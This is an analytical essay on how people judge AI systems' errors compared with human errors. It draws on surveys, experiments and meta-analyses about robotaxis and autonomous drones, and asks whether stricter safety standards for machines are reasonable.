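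Among people with the same general attitude to AI, those who worried more about local driving were slightly more favourable to AI drivers. But people who worried more also tended to be less enthusiastic about AI in general, perhaps because they worry about new technology too. That lower enthusiasm made them less favourable to AI drivers, and the two effects almost cancelled out.

Pew collected these answers in August 2024, when far fewer Americans had seen a driverless car. Waymo's total driverless mileage has grown more than fivefold since then. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026), a study of 17 countries, is more recent but covers Level 3 cars, in which a person must stay ready to take over. The study did not fully capture the views of people who had driven such cars, and according to the paper, experience with them could change acceptance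 substantially.

None of this shows whether people who ride in robotaxis, or live in cities with them, set a different standard from everyone else. Shariff and colleagues mention many anecdotes of nervous passengers who quickly became comfortable, and sometimes too trusting. Familiarity might have the opposite effect on people who mainly encounter robotaxis when one is blocking a junction. *Adopting AI: How Familiarity Breeds Both Trust and Contempt* (2023) examined American opinion on autonomous vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence in 2018 and 2020.

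Comparing passengers with other people would not show whether riding in self-driving cars changes how safe people require them to be, because enthusiasts are likely to ride first. In the second survey by Shariff's team, 19 people said they would ride in a self-driving car even if it were among the least safe drivers in the country, while one said the same of a human driver. A better study would question the same residents before a robotaxi service arrived and again a year or two later.

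### The choice between two drones

The best evidence on weapons comes from an experiment in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2024), in which 999 Americans recruited online in June 2022 chose between a human and a machine for the same job. Participants read that the United States had joined a UN-mandated force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria, and that a commander wanted to attack a suspected training camp in a village. The commander could use a drone whose pilot would decide what to hit, or one whose computer program would. Either drone would keep the troops out of danger but might mistake civilians for insurgents.

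The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions that described the risk to civilians differently. They kept the stated risks fairly low, basing them partly on records of American drone strikes in which about one in eight of the dead was a civilian. The researchers reported how the odds of choosing the autonomous drone changed between versions. Applying those changes to that 7%, which corresponds to odds of 7 to 93, gives the approximate shares below.

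| What participants learned | Change in the odds | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| No risk figures | Starting point | 7% |
| Both drones carry the same risk | 2.0 times those with no figures | about 13% |
| Same risk, and officers will answer for unlawful deaths | 1.2 times those with equal risk (not significant) | about 16% |
| The piloted drone is modestly riskier | 10.2 times those with equal risk | about 61% |
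| The piloted drone is much riskier | 1.2 times those with the modest gap (not significant) | about 66% |

When given no risk figures, many participants apparently assumed that the autonomous drone would make more mistakes. When asked to guess the risk of misidentification, a separate sample of 300 Americans gave average estimates of about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one.

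The guesses also predicted which drone people preferred. For each percentage point lower that someone rated the autonomous drone's risk relative to the piloted drone's, the odds of choosing the autonomous drone were 1.036 times as high. Removing the average gap of 18 points would therefore multiply the odds by 1.036¹⁸, or about 1.9, which is very close to the doubling in the main experiment when participants learned that the risks were equal.

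The agreement is encouraging, but both results have weaknesses. People may guess a high risk because they already dislike autonomous weapons. The doubling in the main experiment loses statistical significance when the analysis either excludes participants who could not recall the risk figures or weights the sample to match the American population.

Pessimism about error rates can explain only part of the resistance. If it were the whole explanation, about half of the participants should have chosen the autonomous drone when the risks were equal, but only about 13% did. In the separate sample, people who guessed that the two risks were about equal also tended to prefer the pilot.

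The remaining preference for a pilot was widespread but often weak. The autonomous drone's share rose from about 13% to 61% when it was modestly safer, so roughly half of the participants seem to have wanted a human only if that put no more civilians at risk. A forced choice makes such a preference look stronger than it is, because someone who barely favours the pilot counts the same as someone who finds the alternative repugnant. About a third still chose the pilot when the pilot was much more likely to hit civilians. Some of them may have had a firm moral objection, and others may not have believed or remembered the figures.

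Whether the original guesses were too pessimistic depends on the weapon. The Air Force program that was right only about 25% of the time on overhead images would have deserved a worse score than 55%. The experiment shows that people respond to information about errors, but not that autonomous drones make fewer errors.

The promise that officers would be held accountable made no detectable difference in the original study or in a larger follow-up with 1,037 people. In the follow-up, 57% said it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than other participants to choose that drone. Perhaps one sentence about accountable officers was too little to reassure anyone.

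A month after the main experiment, 836 of the original participants answered questions about human dignity, such as whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans. Those who were more concerned about dignity had been less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but this link disappeared among participants who had read that the autonomous drone was less likely to hit civilians.

### Opinion on military AI beyond the experiment

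Ordinary polls suggest firmer opposition. In Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use*, an earlier poll of 18,795 people, 61% opposed using lethal autonomous weapons in war and 22% supported it. Support varied widely, at 50% in India, 24% in the United States and 20% in Italy. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, points out on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva (2016) that such questions mix views on autonomy with views on weapons, since a person who opposes all weapons will oppose these too. The drone experiment avoids this problem because both options are armed.

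In a 2016 experiment, Horowitz told some participants that autonomous weapons would protect American troops or be more effective than the alternatives, and opposition weakened substantially. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist whose 2013 survey had found that most Americans opposed such weapons, argued in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that his conditions favoured the weapons. Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that he wanted to find the limits of the opposition, and that describing the weapons as worse than others would probably have increased opposition.

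Both have a point, because an experiment that describes only advantages can show that opposition is conditional, but it cannot measure how many people oppose the weapons as they actually are. The same criticism applies to the drone experiment, which never described the autonomous drone as the riskier one.

Earlier experiments also relied heavily on American participants and terrorist targets, and people might be more willing to approve a strike on terrorists. For the 2026 experiment in *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues recruited people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China and varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of misidentification, and the type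 of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese participants were more supportive overall.

In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States, about a wider range of military uses of AI (*Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026). Participants rated six uses from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

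The fully autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom (3.89). These ratings look much more favourable than the Ipsos result, but Ipsos asked about weapons that independently select and attack targets in war. Jungherr and colleagues described a defensive system on a battlefield, where respondents may not picture civilians.

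Survey respondents found software that suggests air-strike targets for a person to review more acceptable than the fully autonomous system, so the public seems to think it important that a person makes the last decision. Yet the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the last decision, and this protected nobody because they had so little information. A survey question cannot easily distinguish such poorly informed control from a careful check.

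The belief that AI benefits society was the strongest predictor of support across the six uses. A moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions was linked to support for the fully autonomous system, but hardly at all to support for the six uses overall. People who thought AI was risky were slightly more supportive, perhaps because they feared that other countries would use it first. Few people know much about military software, so they may judge it largely by the AI they use at home or at work.

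### From stated preferences to behaviour

The limits people set on risk in surveys are a poor guide to the risks they will tolerate. Half of the South Korean participants would accept no more than about 10 deaths per million people a year from human-driven cars. The actual rate was more than eight times that, and South Koreans still used the roads because they needed to travel. If people treat robotaxis the same way, many who set a very high standard in a survey will ride in one that doesn't meet it when it is late and no other car is available.

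The ratio between the safety standards people set for machines and for human drivers is probably more reliable than either standard alone. If people exaggerate their caution by the same factor in both cases, the exaggeration cancels out. But the ratio could change with experience, since people know what it is like to ride with a human driver and mostly have to imagine riding with a machine driver.

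Waymo gives half a million rides a week, so a substantial number of people are willing to ride in a driverless car. The ride count doesn't measure how many others refuse, or whether passengers have looked at the safety record. Passengers may care more about the price, the wait or not having to talk to a driver. Pedestrians and other drivers can't choose whether to share the road with robotaxis, and can express their opinion of them only through complaints, votes and pressure on regulators.

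The same is true of autonomous weapons, which citizens do not choose for themselves. Rosendorf and colleagues argue that a ban could lose public support if the weapons become better than people at telling civilians from fighters. That is plausible, but they gave participants in their experiment the error rates as facts about the scenario. In a real war, the figures would come from an army or a manufacturer with an interest in making the weapons look accurate, and the public might reasonably doubt them. Opinion could move much less than it did in the experiment, even if the weapons had improved.

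## Why a machine's error is often judged more harshly than a person's

In the drone experiment, most participants preferred a human pilot even when both drones carried the same risk to civilians. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, which means choosing a human's judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm performs at least as well. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) also includes "softer" forms, in which people prefer a human without clear evidence about which performs better.

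Before people judge a machine harshly for an error, they notice the error and revise their opinion of the machine. They may also decide that it should never have had the job, and look for someone to blame. Most experiments test only one of these steps, so some results only seem to conflict.

### Losing confidence after an error

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to play a business school admissions officer. Participants predicted past students' percentile ranks among their classmates from eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. The researchers randomly chose whether each participant first saw 15 results for the model, for themselves, for both or for neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own next ten predictions or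 the model's. The bonus was $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the student's actual rank.

Both the model and the participants predicted poorly. The model missed by about 23 percentiles on average and the participants by about 27. Betting on the model would have earned people more, $1.78 on average compared with $1.38, but those who had seen its results were much less likely to bet on it than those who had not.

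People lost more confidence in the model after seeing its results than they lost in themselves after seeing their own, even though the model was the better forecaster. Participants with no feedback rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, while those who had seen only the model's results rated it at 2.49. Confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 without feedback and 2.47 after seeing their own results, a fall small enough to be due to chance.

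Across all five studies, 741 people saw both sets of results, and 610 of them saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even people who had seen the model do better were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had not seen it perform. The effect also appeared when the alternative was a stranger's predictions, so pride in one's own judgement cannot fully explain it. Pride may still contribute, because participants chose the model more often over a stranger's predictions than over their own.

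The human forecasters in these studies made 13% to 97% more error than the model. According to Waymo's figures, human drivers have about 460% more injury crashes than its cars. Dietvorst and colleagues assume that a large enough advantage would overcome the aversion, but they did not try to find out how large it must be. Even if Waymo's advantage is large enough, few people see the two crash records side by side.

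### Expecting perfection, and expecting the error to recur

One common explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect and feel let down by any error. In another of the five studies, participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. Those given no feedback expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They expected to get 17 right themselves, but got 2.

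Participants who had seen only the model's results halved their estimate for it, to 15 states, and those who had seen only their own results halved their estimate for themselves, to 8. On this measure, people learned as much from their own errors as from the model's. But only their general confidence in the model fell significantly, perhaps because it had started higher.

Disappointment that a model is imperfect does not fully explain why people are less likely to choose it after seeing its errors. Participants in every group still thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Even among those who believed this, 55% of the people who had seen the model's errors chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

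What people infer from an error may matter more than disappointment. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes a "perfect automation schema", in which people take any error as evidence that a system is fundamentally inadequate, while they put a person's error down to circumstances. A calculation with invented figures shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose someone believes that a machine either works and errs 1% of the time, or is defective and errs 50% of the time, and starts out 5% sure that it is defective. After one error, the chance that it is defective rises to:

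(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 72%

Suppose the same observer thinks that careful people err 5% of the time and careless people 20%, and again starts with a 5% chance that the person is careless. One error raises that chance to only 17%. The observer reasoned correctly both times, but the results differ because the observer believes that machines either work or don't, while people vary by degrees.

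People also doubt that machines improve. Dietvorst's participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and at getting better with practice. If that belief makes people judge machine errors more harshly, evidence of learning should soften their judgment, and it seems to. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people trust an algorithm more when they see its errors as opportunities for it to learn. *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, 2025) reported experiments with 905 participants in which the preference for humans over AI shrank significantly when both improved over time. One of the tasks was designing tattoos, so the result may not apply to driving. A robotaxi company that announces a software fix makes a similar claim about learning, but the public can check it against later incidents, as Austin's school district did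 with the buses.

### Preferring a chance of a near-perfect answer

Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti tested a different explanation in nine studies with 4,820 participants. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020) reports that people have "diminishing sensitivity" to error. The difference between an exact forecast and one that is off by two feels larger than that between forecasts that are off by 10 and by 12.

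This can make a worse forecaster more attractive. Suppose the felt badness of an error is its square root, an invented rule with roughly the right shape. An algorithm that is always off by 4 has a felt badness of 2. A person who is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half has a larger average error, 5, but an average felt badness of only √10 / 2, or about 1.6, so someone who judged by feel would choose the person.

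Chicago Booth, the business school where both researchers worked, describes an experiment in which people would pay more for a model with a better chance of perfect forecasts than for others with the same average performance. In another, the researchers varied how predictable the task was. The algorithm always used the best possible strategy, but participants relied on their own predictions more often as the task became less predictable, even when they recognised that the algorithm did better on average. People may therefore be least willing to use a machine in unfamiliar conditions, whether or not it performs better than they would.

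The explanation fits the 2015 results poorly, because those participants thought the model was more likely to be exactly right, yet many still bet on themselves. It also fits ordinary driving poorly. Nearly every trip ends without a crash, so a passenger who wanted the best chance of a flawless trip should take the car that crashes less often. The explanation fits rare, strange events better, because a passenger may imagine a person finding exactly the right response. In the 2015 studies, participants thought people were better than the model at detecting exceptions among students, though not among states.

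Dietvorst has also suggested that people treat human judgement as the default. According to Chicago Booth, they ask whether an algorithm meets a performance target when they should ask whether it would do better than a person. Someone who thinks this way could reject a self-driving car for missing a safety standard that human drivers miss by more.

### Obvious errors and inhuman ones

A car looks foolish when it drives past a row of cones into a closed lane, but not when it brakes slightly late. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, define a blatant mistake as one that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise. In four experiments, people relied less on algorithms after seeing them make such mistakes. Mistakes that were just as wrong but harder to spot reduced reliance less, both for a predictive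 model and for a language model that solved reasoning problems.

In two of the experiments, participants avoided another person after an obvious mistake much as they avoided the algorithm. Some of what looks like prejudice against machines may therefore be a general reaction to obvious mistakes, and machines may make more mistakes that look obvious to people.

These experiments varied how obvious a mistake was, which is different from whether a person would make it. People often make the obvious mistake of driving into floodwater, but almost no one would drive past a school bus's stop arm to get out of the bus's way. A good test would compare reactions to two such errors after checking that people found them equally obvious and equally dangerous. Without such a test, it is plausible but unproven that machine errors reduce trust more when a person would not make them.

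### Whether a machine should decide at all

Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), asked Americans and Canadians how acceptable it was for a person or a machine to make various life-changing decisions. Each participant read about only one of the two. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| Decision | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
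| Parole for a prisoner | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

Bigman and Gray attribute part of the gap to machines' lack of a mind. Participants rated how well the decision-maker could think and plan, and how much it could feel things such as pain and fear. In the parole study, the computer scored 2.73 for thinking and 1.20 for feeling, while a human committee scored 3.88 and 3.70. Participants who thought the decision-maker had more of a mind found its role more acceptable, and in several of the studies these ratings of mind statistically accounted for the whole gap between person and machine.

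This correlation does not establish a cause, and a direct test did not clearly support one. The researchers gave a medical computer an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions. Its score for feeling rose from 1.14 to 1.95, but its acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect that an emotional machine unsettled people, which would have cancelled out any benefit.

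These ratings also reflect views about who should decide, and people can object to a machine's role before anything goes wrong. In a further study of the drone strike, some participants read that it had succeeded and others that it had failed. Failure lowered the ratings of the officer and the computer by similar amounts. A machine's lack of a mind therefore better explains why people object to it making the decision at all than why they would judge its errors more harshly, though after a crash the two reactions would be hard to tell apart.

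Accuracy can outweigh the objection when people compare the options directly. When a doctor and a computer both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer, but 72% chose it when its rate was 95%. When each participant rated only one of them, the higher success rate made no detectable difference. A news report of a robotaxi crash is much more like the second design, since it describes one machine without the human driver who might have been in its place.

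A machine's lack of intentions can also lead people to judge it less harshly. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff write in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, perhaps because they do not suspect the algorithm of discriminating on purpose.

### Blame and military orders

Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, in *AI in the Sky*, separated what people think a machine should do from how much they blame it afterwards. Their story is based on the film *Eye in the Sky*. Terrorists are preparing a suicide attack, commanders have approved a missile strike, and a child is in the blast zone. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system then either launches the missile or cancels the strike.

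Participants applied the same norm to the pilot, the drone and the AI, with between 80% and 83% saying that each should launch the lethal strike. But in the first study, with 720 participants, people blamed the machines slightly more than the pilot for launching the strike, and blamed the pilot more for cancelling it. A second study produced the same pattern.

Malle and colleagues think the difference comes from which justifications people accept. A pilot who launches can be excused for carrying out an approved plan, while one who cancels is defying it. People seem to see a machine as less bound by the chain of command, so the commanders' approval does less to excuse it for launching or to condemn it for cancelling. In a third study, the researchers told some participants that the commanders had given the pilot full authority to decide. The extra blame for cancelling fell from more than 20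 points out of 100 to 8.5, which is consistent with the explanation, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, add that people can imagine being in the human's position but not the machine's. A reader can picture being Captain Rogers on the Vincennes, but not the Patriot software that misidentified the Tornado.

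The differences in blame were small and came from a selected group. In the first study, the researchers excluded 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone for denying that a machine could be a moral agent. Most of those excluded had assigned the machine little or no blame. After a real accident, such people would presumably look for a manufacturer or commander to hold responsible.

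### Imagining what the machine could have done

People sometimes fault a self-driving car for a crash that another driver caused. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in experiments that a blameless car attracted more attention when it was self-driving, so people more readily imagined ways it could have avoided the accident or reduced the harm. As a result, they judged its maker more liable than a human driver in the same position. After the Dallas crash, in which an SUV threw a pedestrian into a Waymo, readers could easily wonder whether the Waymo might have stopped sooner, though few would ask that about an ordinary car.

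If unfamiliarity makes the machine stand out, the effect should weaken as such cars become common. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested a related idea with 594 Americans. Participants read that a college normally used either human admissions officers or an algorithm, and that either the officers or the algorithm had failed to spot 16 of 30 students who would not graduate. They rated how serious and worrying this was from 1 to 6.

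| Usual decision-maker | Person's error | Algorithm's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human officers | 4.23 | 5.01 | 0.78 |
| Algorithm | 4.60 | 4.91 | 0.31 |

Making the algorithm the usual choice removed about 60% of the gap, mostly because people became harsher about the human's error. What was usual had an even stronger influence on which method participants recommended for the future. Where algorithms were usual, participants were even biased against humans who made errors.

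The experiment does not separate the effect of a method being customary from the effect of its seeming reliable. Tariq and colleagues described the conventional method as ten years old, used by 85% of the industry and essential to the system, and a reasonable person might take all three as signs that it works. Robotaxis that have been in a city for years would likewise seem both customary and reliable.

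### When people prefer the machine or blame the human

Bonnefon and colleagues report that, across many experiments, people blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash and judge the crash as more severe. The pattern reverses when a person and a machine share control and both make mistakes. In a 2020 study led by Edmond Awad, participants read about a pedestrian killed by a car with two drivers, one of whom could correct the other. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants reduced the machine's share of the blame.

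After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the human supervisor and not the company. It is unclear why people blame the human more in such cases, but one possibility is that they see catching the machine's errors as the supervisor's whole job, however hard it is to stay alert. A robotaxi is more exposed to blame than a supervised car because it has no supervisor to share the blame. If an army has a person approve targets, that person may be blamed for the software's mistakes.

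People also often take a machine's advice willingly. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, compared how far people moved their estimates after receiving advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Logg and colleagues found that participants gave more weight to the same kind of advice when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person. Someone who first guesses 100, is advised 200 and settles on 140 has given the advice a weight of 0.4. The preference weakened when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among professional forecasters, who relied less on the algorithm than lay people did and were less accurate as a result, which Logg and colleagues call paradoxical.

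This mostly agrees with the 2015 studies, in which people who had not seen the model's errors also had more confidence in it than in themselves. The two sets of results conflict only if algorithm aversion means a dislike of algorithms in general. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) likewise found experimentally that participants showed no bias towards human answers when evaluating answers to economic questions.

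### How large the aversion is

Two recent meta-analyses combine these mixed findings from many experiments and report the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) covers 440 results from 76,142 people and finds an average d of −0.21, where the minus sign indicates aversion to AI. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of an AI about 56% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected if there were no difference.

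The average conceals a great deal. According to the study's full results, published as *Descriptive Statistics*, a new experiment could plausibly find anything from strong aversion (−1.20) to a strong preference for AI (0.78). Some of the differences are informative:

| Condition | Average d |
|---|---|
| AI performs worse than the human | −0.53 |
| AI performs equally well | −0.23 |
| AI performs better | −0.11 (not significant) |
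| The human is an expert | −0.27 |
| The human is not an expert | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Studies from 2015 to 2019 | −0.42 |
| Studies since 2020 | −0.12 |
| Transport | −0.80 |

Aversion shrinks as the machine's relative performance improves, as in the drone experiment. The figure for transport is the largest of any field, but it comes from only seven results, and the true value could be anywhere from about −0.1 to −1.5. The studies end in 2023, before robotaxis were common in several American cities, so aversion may have declined further since then.

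*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pools 442 results and finds that people preferred the AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment (d = 0.27). When either condition was not met, they preferred the human (d = −0.50). A taxi ride requires little personal treatment, so on this account acceptance of robotaxis should depend mainly on whether people believe they are capable.

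The two meta-analyses have conflicting results on robots. The first finds the strongest aversion to AI in physical form (−0.83, from 13 results), while the second finds that appreciation is more pronounced for physical robots than for intangible algorithms. This conflict is important because a robotaxi is a physical robot, and it may come from differences in the robots and tasks each study sampled. Both studies pool general reactions to AI, such as liking it or being willing to use it, and neither measures how much more people punish a machine than a person for the same error.

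High stakes may increase aversion to algorithms. *When it really matters* (2026) found in a laboratory experiment that people were less willing to use a visibly better algorithm when the decision was particularly important. In the first meta-analysis, aversion was somewhat stronger for tasks with serious consequences (−0.28, compared with −0.17), but that difference could be due to chance.

### What reduces the aversion

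The best-known remedy is to give people some control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, people were considerably more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. They hardly cared how large an adjustment the researchers allowed. They also made better forecasts, because the algorithm's answer, slightly altered, was still better than their own. Afterwards, they were more satisfied and more likely to choose an algorithm again.

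*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 32 experiments on various remedies for aversion to algorithms and found a modest average effect of 0.23. Changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm worked best (0.55), such as by telling them how many others had found it useful or describing the task in more objective terms. Explanations of how the AI works look less promising. In the 2025 meta-analysis of 440 results, aversion was almost the same with an explanation (−0.22) as without one (−0.21), though only 13 of the results involved an explanation.

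People are also more willing to accept a machine that advises a person than one that decides alone. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about the risky operation, 64 chose a doctor advised by the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone and 4 chose the computer alone.

*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) reviews economic experiments in which people also rely too much on deficient systems, as the Patriot crew did, so more trust is not always better. Telling people that everyone else uses a machine would raise their trust in a bad machine as much as in a good one.

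Adjustment is also harder to offer in a car than in a forecast. Small changes to a prediction do little harm, but letting a passenger briefly take the wheel would bring back the handover problem. A robotaxi company could instead let passengers choose the route or tell the car to pull over. That would give passengers some control, but it would give none to the cyclist or fire crew outside, who also judge the car's mistakes.

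## Whether stricter standards for machines are reasonable

There could be good reasons to demand extra safety from robotaxis, though distrusting them because they seem inhuman may be a poor one. A stricter standard could require a machine to cause much less harm than people do, to come with more evidence than a new human driver would need, or to behave competently in every situation. An argument for one of these requirements often does little to support the others.

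### The case against stricter standards

In *Robophobia* (2022), Andrew Keane Woods, a law professor at the University of Arizona, argues that bias against machine decision-makers causes deaths. He thinks people should ask whether a machine does better than whoever does the job now, rather than whether it has flaws. He compares people who look only at a machine's risks to parents who refuse the measles vaccine because of its side effects and ignore the risk of measles. In the 1970s, pilots warned that automated flight controls would create new dangers. Woods accepts that they were right, but the gains in safety were far larger.

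He also rejects the defence that people are entitled to prefer humans. A patient who chooses a less accurate human surgeon bears most of the risk himself, whereas someone who insists on driving when a safer automated car is available endangers other road users.

Woods suggests that one could justify allowing self-driving cars that were 20% worse than human drivers if wide use would quickly make them several times better. Suppose such cars did 10% of the driving in a country with 40,000 road deaths a year. They would cause 800 extra deaths a year. If they became 50% safer than people after two years, they would then save 2,000 lives a year and make up for the 1,600 extra deaths within ten months. If they never improved, the extra deaths would bring no benefit, so the argument depends on how reliable the forecast of improvement is.

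Some of Woods's examples are weak. He contrasts Arizona's decision to stop Uber's tests after one death in 2018 with the lack of any special response to the 1,010 deaths in crashes with human drivers there that year. But human drivers covered tens of billions of miles, while Uber's test cars had covered only about three million. At the national death rate, human drivers would have had about a 3% chance of a fatal crash in that distance. One death cannot establish Uber's crash rate, but it was a good reason for suspicion.

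Woods also cites Tesla's claim of one crash per 3.34 million miles with its driver-assistance features on, compared with one per 492,000 miles for American drivers in general. But people were supervising those Teslas, often on freeways, where crashes are rarer per mile. Waymo's record supports his argument much better, though most of it came after he wrote.

### The cost of waiting for nearly perfect cars

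In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing automated cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*. Over the long term, the earlier introduction saved more lives under every combination of conditions they explored.

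These results depend on assumptions that the model's users supply about how much people will drive, how the safety of ordinary cars will change, and when automated cars will arrive. RAND says the model does not predict how quickly automated cars will spread or improve.

A much simpler model, with invented figures, shows where the savings come from. Suppose that 40,000 people a year would die if only humans drove. Automated cars gain 2 percentage points of all driving each year after regulators admit them, and their safety advantage rises steadily from 10% to 90% over the first 15 years under either policy. For each year:

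lives saved = 40,000 × automated share of driving × safety advantage

| Policy | Lives saved in years 1–15 | Lives saved in years 16–30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit at 10% safer | 62,500 | 248,400 | 310,900 |
| Wait for 90% safer | 0 | 86,400 | 86,400 |

Early admission saves about 224,500 more lives, but 72% of that difference comes after year 15, when the cars are equally safe under both policies. Most of the benefit arises because automated cars are already common when they become very safe.

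The result therefore depends heavily on whether people use the early cars. If mediocre cars put people off, and the automated share grew by only half a percentage point a year throughout, admitting them early would save about 78,000 lives, fewer than waiting would. This is plausible, since only 11% of the Americans surveyed by Shariff and colleagues would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

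Deployment so far has not tested the choice between these policies. In Waymo's own comparison at 7.1 million miles, its cars already had 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so the public never had to decide about a Waymo that was only slightly safer. The reduction is now 82%. Kalra and Groves expected cars to become safer with experience on the road, but this figure has not improved, perhaps because Waymo has moved into new areas and the benchmark has changed.

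Automated cars have also spread slowly. All of Waymo's driverless miles add up to less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a single year. The cost of building fleets and entering new cities has probably limited the number of lives saved more than strict safety thresholds have.

A 10% threshold would also be very hard to enforce for deaths. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, concluded that test-driving alone could not supply enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars went on sale. Let N be the number of deaths expected from human drivers over some distance. A fleet that is 10% safer should have 0.1N fewer deaths, and this shortfall has to be larger than chance would easily produce:

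0.1N > 1.645 × √(0.9N)

The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence in a one-sided test. Solving for N gives about 244 deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, reaching that number would take about 22 billion miles, more than 80 times Waymo's total. Injury crashes are more common, so about 65 million miles would be enough at Waymo's human benchmark rate. A regulator who wants evidence about deaths before millions of people use a car therefore has to look for a large safety margin, because only a large one can be detected early. This is a reason to be strict even if a death caused by a machine is no worse than any other.

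### Faults that every car shares

Two systems can have the same expected number of deaths and still present very different risks. Imagine two fleets of 1,000 cars:

- **Independent errors.** Each car has a 1% chance per year of an error that kills one person, whatever happens to the other cars. The fleet kills about ten people in a typical year and almost never more than 20.
- **Shared errors.** Each year there is a 1% chance that a software fault makes every car kill one person on the same day. In 99 years out of 100 nobody dies, and in the other year 1,000 people do.

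The expected number of deaths is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 a year for both fleets. Someone who cares only about expected deaths should be indifferent between them, although 1,000 deaths in one day would overwhelm hospitals, which might cause further deaths.

The greater problem is that a regulator could learn almost nothing from the second fleet's crash record. After ten years, the first fleet would have killed about 100 people, and the regulator would have a good estimate of its danger. The second would have a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of a perfect record, in which case the regulator would probably think it much safer. The confidence intervals around Waymo's crash counts don't account for such a fault either, because they treat crashes as separate events.

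On the other hand, an operator can stop a whole fleet at once. If the operator noticed the shared fault after 20 deaths and halted every car, the expected number of deaths would fall from 10 a year to 0.2. Nobody can halt all human drivers who share a bad habit. The danger of shared software therefore depends on how quickly the operator notices a fault, which a limit on the average crash rate doesn't test. Regulators could instead require companies to try each update on a few cars first and to show that they can stop the rest.

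A fault that causes no crashes can take a long time to notice. Waymo finished sending out its first school bus correction eight weeks after the first known incident.

In war, an enemy may find the shared fault first and choose when to exploit it. US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the Pentagon that adversaries could trick hastily fielded weapons into killing friendly troops or local civilians, to make allies withdraw access to their bases. Tests on ordinary targets would not measure the risk of such deception.

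### Who bears the remaining risk

Total deaths can fall even as deaths in one group rise. Suppose automated cars cut a city's road deaths from 40 a year to 20 by making people in cars safer, but raise the number of pedestrians killed from 5 to 10. Woods accepts that society might reasonably reject a machine that distributes harm like this, especially if the extra harm falls on people who are already disadvantaged.

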